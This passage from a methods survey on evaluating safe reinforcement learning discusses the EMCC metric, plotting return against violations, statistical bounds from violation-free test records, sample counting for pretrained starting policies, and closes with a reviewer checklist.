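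Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed the last measure in the table, under the name expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They argue that a long stay in a forbidden area usually does more harm than several brief entries and teaches the agent less, because only the steps near the edge help it learn where the edge is. For a batch $D$ of training episodes, they calculate

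$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\;\frac{\text{longest run of unsafe steps in }\tau}{\text{length of }\tau}.$$

EMCC is the average of this number over many batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training and average only the worst tenth of the batches. A 50-step episode with eight unsafe steps in a row scores 0.16. If the eight unsafe steps come in bursts of at most three, it scores 0.06.

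One of the tests of EMCC used Circle2D, a small task designed for the purpose. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but the circle is off-limits apart from a corridor that leads in from the left. The agent starts on the right, so it has to go around the circle to reach the corridor. At level 0 the circle is solid, and bumping into it has a cost of 1. From level 1 on, the agent can enter the circle directly at a cost of 1 per step. Levels 2 and 3 add dead ends where the agent can get stuck. An episode lasts up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5.

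Runs lasted 1 million steps on all four levels and 10 million steps on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the limit was 25. Each of the five algorithms ran with three seeds. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian learn only from their latest batch of episodes. The others build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier, SAC-LB adds a smoothed log barrier, and WCSAC adds a limit on the average cost of the worst half of episodes. The table shows some results where the algorithms' ranking depends on the measure.

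| Task | Algorithm | Final cost | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 8.3 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 9.0 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Point Circle | CPO | 13 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Point Circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 75 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
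| Point Circle | SAC-Lagrangian | 182 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

On Circle2D, WCSAC has a much better final cost than CPO, the same cost rate and a worse EMCC. Its final policy obeys the limit, but its worst training episodes contained much longer violations. On Point Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian has a better final cost and cost rate than SAC-Lagrangian but a worse EMCC.

An agent can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC in every third of training on Circle2D's level 3, but its final policy has a cost of 9, above the limit of 5. The agent drives straight through the forbidden circle, which takes nine steps, and 9/50 is only 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recommend looking at EMCC together with the cost curve. If EMCC is low and steady while the cost stays above the limit, the agent has probably stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

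EMCC also makes some comparisons unfair, because it takes the worst episode of each batch and the methods used different batch sizes. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 episodes per batch (20 on Point Circle), while the SAC methods collected one. If 5% of an agent's episodes contain a long violation, 40% of its ten-episode batches contain at least one. CPO's lower score on Circle2D is convincing because larger batches tend to raise the score. TRPO-Lagrangian's higher score on Point Circle may be partly due to its larger batches.

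EMCC suits harm that builds up over time, such as minutes spent in a pedestrian lane. It is less suited to the warehouse's shelf collisions, because a robot can hit a shelf hard in a single step.

Three seeds are also very few. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested how many are enough by training one unconstrained and seven constrained algorithms with 20 seeds each on *CRAX*, a fast simulated benchmark for constrained agents. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a final score was about ±40% of the average. With five seeds it was ±22%, and further seeds narrowed it much less. On two tasks the first three runs happened to be similar, which made the interval narrower than it was with all 20. EMCC may vary less or more than these scores, but a difference between 0.19 and 0.20 is too small to read much into.

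### Plotting return against violations

A learning curve plots an agent's returns against the number of steps it has taken. The experimenter can also plot the same returns against the total number of violations so far, which shows how much the agent improved for a given number of violations. Suppose two warehouse robots learn as follows, where each shelf collision counts as a violation.

| Episodes | Bold robot: return | Bold robot: collisions so far | Careful robot: return | Careful robot: collisions so far |
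|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 300 | 3 | 20 |
| 200 | 7 | 500 | 4 | 40 |
| 400 | 9 | 700 | 5 | 80 |
| 800 | 10 | 800 | 6 | 160 |

The bold robot has the higher return at every row, so a plot against episodes favors it. But the careful robot does better if the owner accepts only 80 collisions, because it can train for 400 episodes and reach a return of 5, while the bold robot has to stop after about 27 episodes with a return of about 1. With a budget of 500 collisions, the bold robot reaches 7, which the careful robot can never match if it levels off at 6. The warehouse owner, who allows 600 collisions and 200 episodes, should therefore choose the bold robot, but an owner whose shelves are too fragile for that many collisions should choose the careful one.

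The plot against steps is still necessary. A robot that only repeats its known safe policy may have no violations, so on the other plot it would be a single point at zero. A robot that started from the same return and learned slowly and safely, without improving much, would look the same. Other agents commit many violations and learn almost nothing. In one test in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), the agent had to find a 12-step sequence of actions. Its best reward was 0.021 out of 1, and its total violation, by a signed count, was about 1,200.

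Tomilin and colleagues summarize each curve with one number, computed from the same runs. Reward efficiency is the average return over training divided by the best final return of any constrained method on that task. Cumulative violation is the average excess over the limit, as a fraction of the limit. P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent breaks the constraint, had the highest average efficiency of the four methods they compared on these measures, 0.59 against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID version. It also had the highest violation on seven of the eight tasks. When a simulated humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, P3O exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average during training, but its final policy stayed within it, so a table of final results would not show the violation.

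These rankings may not carry over to other tasks. In OmniSafe's case study, P3O had a steadier cost than PPO-Lagrangian and slightly less reward, roughly the opposite of its results in CRAX. Settings also affect the rankings. On one CRAX task, a stricter cap on the size of each policy update raised the return of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader.

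A method can also look safe because its agent does very little. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a method that uses an image-and-text model to guide a simulated car. It reports that the method cut the rate of catastrophic episodes on the hardest driving task from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the method's episodes, mostly from two of the ten seeds, had no cost and hardly any return, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Part of the improvement may therefore come from cars that barely moved.

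To guard against this, *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) groups results by return and compares the share of unsafe episodes within each group. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the training episodes in which the agent reached its goal without breaking any constraint. An agent scores zero if it does nothing or if it breaks a constraint every time it reaches the goal. But if 500 of 1,000 episodes are safe successes, the other 500 could be harmless failures or collisions, so the number of violations should be reported too.

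### What a record without violations proves

Suppose the final policy runs for 300 independent episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$ per episode, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%, so the record rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, $n$ clean episodes give an upper bound of about

$$p\le\frac{3}{n}.$$

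To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the designer needs about 30,000 clean episodes, meaning episodes without a violation. At five minutes each, that is 104 days of continuous driving. If the robot has one violation, the requirement rises to about 47,000 episodes. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. The 0.005% limit for the pedestrian lane would take 60,000 clean episodes to confirm with 95% confidence.

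Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and that it matters how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the warehouse's sensors miss half of all collisions, 300 episodes with no recorded collisions support a bound of only 2%. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If only 30 of the 300 episodes were on a wet floor, the bound for wet floors is about 10%.

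The episodes must also be independent. If the danger depends on how staff stacked the shelves that morning, ten episodes on the same day are closer to one observation than to ten.

The policy keeps changing during training, which weakens the inference much more. A clean record limits only the average violation rate across all the policies that ran. Suppose the first 290 episodes carry no risk, but each of the last ten runs a new policy that drives faster and has a 20% chance of a violation. There is still an 11% chance that all 300 episodes are clean. The latest policy may have run only once, so its own record gives almost no evidence of its risk. It may also be riskier than earlier policies, because an agent that starts cautiously often gets more reward by moving closer to the limit. The designer therefore has to freeze the final policy and test it separately.

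Training adds further uncertainty because a different seed may produce a different policy. If all five runs of an algorithm obey the limit, as SOOPER's did in simulation, the upper bound on the share of runs that would break it is still 45%. If all 25 of 25 runs obey it, the bound falls to 11%. A clean record is even less informative when the run was picked as the best of several. A policy with a 1% violation rate has only a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation, but if ten such policies each run 300 episodes, there is a 40% chance that at least one has no violations.

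### Counting the samples behind a safe start

Most methods that stay safe from the first episode start with a safe policy or a model that someone had to produce beforehand. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on Safety Gym's PointGoal1 task with a starting policy trained on 2 million recorded transitions, or single steps of experience. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 2,000 episodes of data before SOOPER begins.

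In another test on the same task, the agents had 200 episodes of online training. If the test here also used 200 episodes, SOOPER took 200,000 steps online and 2.2 million in total. The table compares this with two alternatives. One starts from scratch and trains for 10 million steps, as the Point robots did in the original Safety Gym experiments. The other is a hypothetical method that starts from the same recorded data as SOOPER but needs twice as many online steps.

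| What counts as a sample | SOOPER | Training from nothing | Slower method, same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online steps | 200,000 | 10 million (50 times as many) | 400,000 (twice as many) |
| Online and recorded steps | 2.2 million | 10 million (4.5 times as many) | 2.4 million (9% more) |

The runs that started from scratch may not reach the same return, so 50 and 4.5 only illustrate how much the result depends on what is counted. Wendl and colleagues' own comparisons are fair in this respect because every algorithm started from the same policy.

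Whether to count the recorded transitions along with the online steps depends on where the data came from. A warehouse that has recorded its deliveries for years already has the data, so only the online steps are new. A new warehouse would have to collect the data first, so the total is the right count. Violations in the recorded data count too. If a policy exactly at a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode had collected the 2 million transitions, they would contain 50,000 unsafe steps.

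Researchers should also report simulator steps, but separately from real steps. CRAX can simulate about 1 million steps per second on some tasks, so 10 million steps take ten seconds. A real race car that receives 60 commands per second would need 46 hours for the same number. Combining the two counts would make the simulator seem to take far more time than it does, while omitting simulator steps would hide how the agent became safe. In the race car test with recorded data, the 25,000 real steps took only about ten minutes to collect, but the policy that drove the car had learned in a simulator.

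Human time should be reported on a third line. The Atari experiments with human intervention took 4.5 hours of watching per game, and building a simulator or a backup controller may take an engineer weeks. Test episodes can also go uncounted. If an experimenter runs 128 test episodes after each of 200 training episodes, the tests add 25,600 episodes. This hardly matters in simulation, but a robot on a real floor could hit a shelf in any of them.

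### A list for reviewers

1. State the limit, what it applies to (each step, each episode or an average) and whether an unconstrained agent breaks it. On two of CRAX's eight easiest tasks, unconstrained PPO ended within the limit, so obeying it there was no achievement.
2. Report return and total violations at the same points in training, and count violations from the first step.
3. Plot return against steps and against violations, with a separate line for each seed.
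4. Give the cost rate, the worst single episode and the longest run of unsafe steps. For EMCC, use equal batch sizes for all methods.
5. Use at least five seeds, and include failed runs and extreme episodes.
6. Report how many episodes had almost no return, so that readers can spot idle agents.
7. Tune the baselines as carefully as the new method, and test more than one limit. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15, it lost much more reward than it gained when they raised the limit to 35.
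8. For a claim of no violations, give the number of test episodes under the frozen policy, the upper bound on the rate, and the kinds of violation that the sensors could miss.
9. List recorded data, simulator steps, real steps, test episodes and human hours separately, with the violations that occurred in each.
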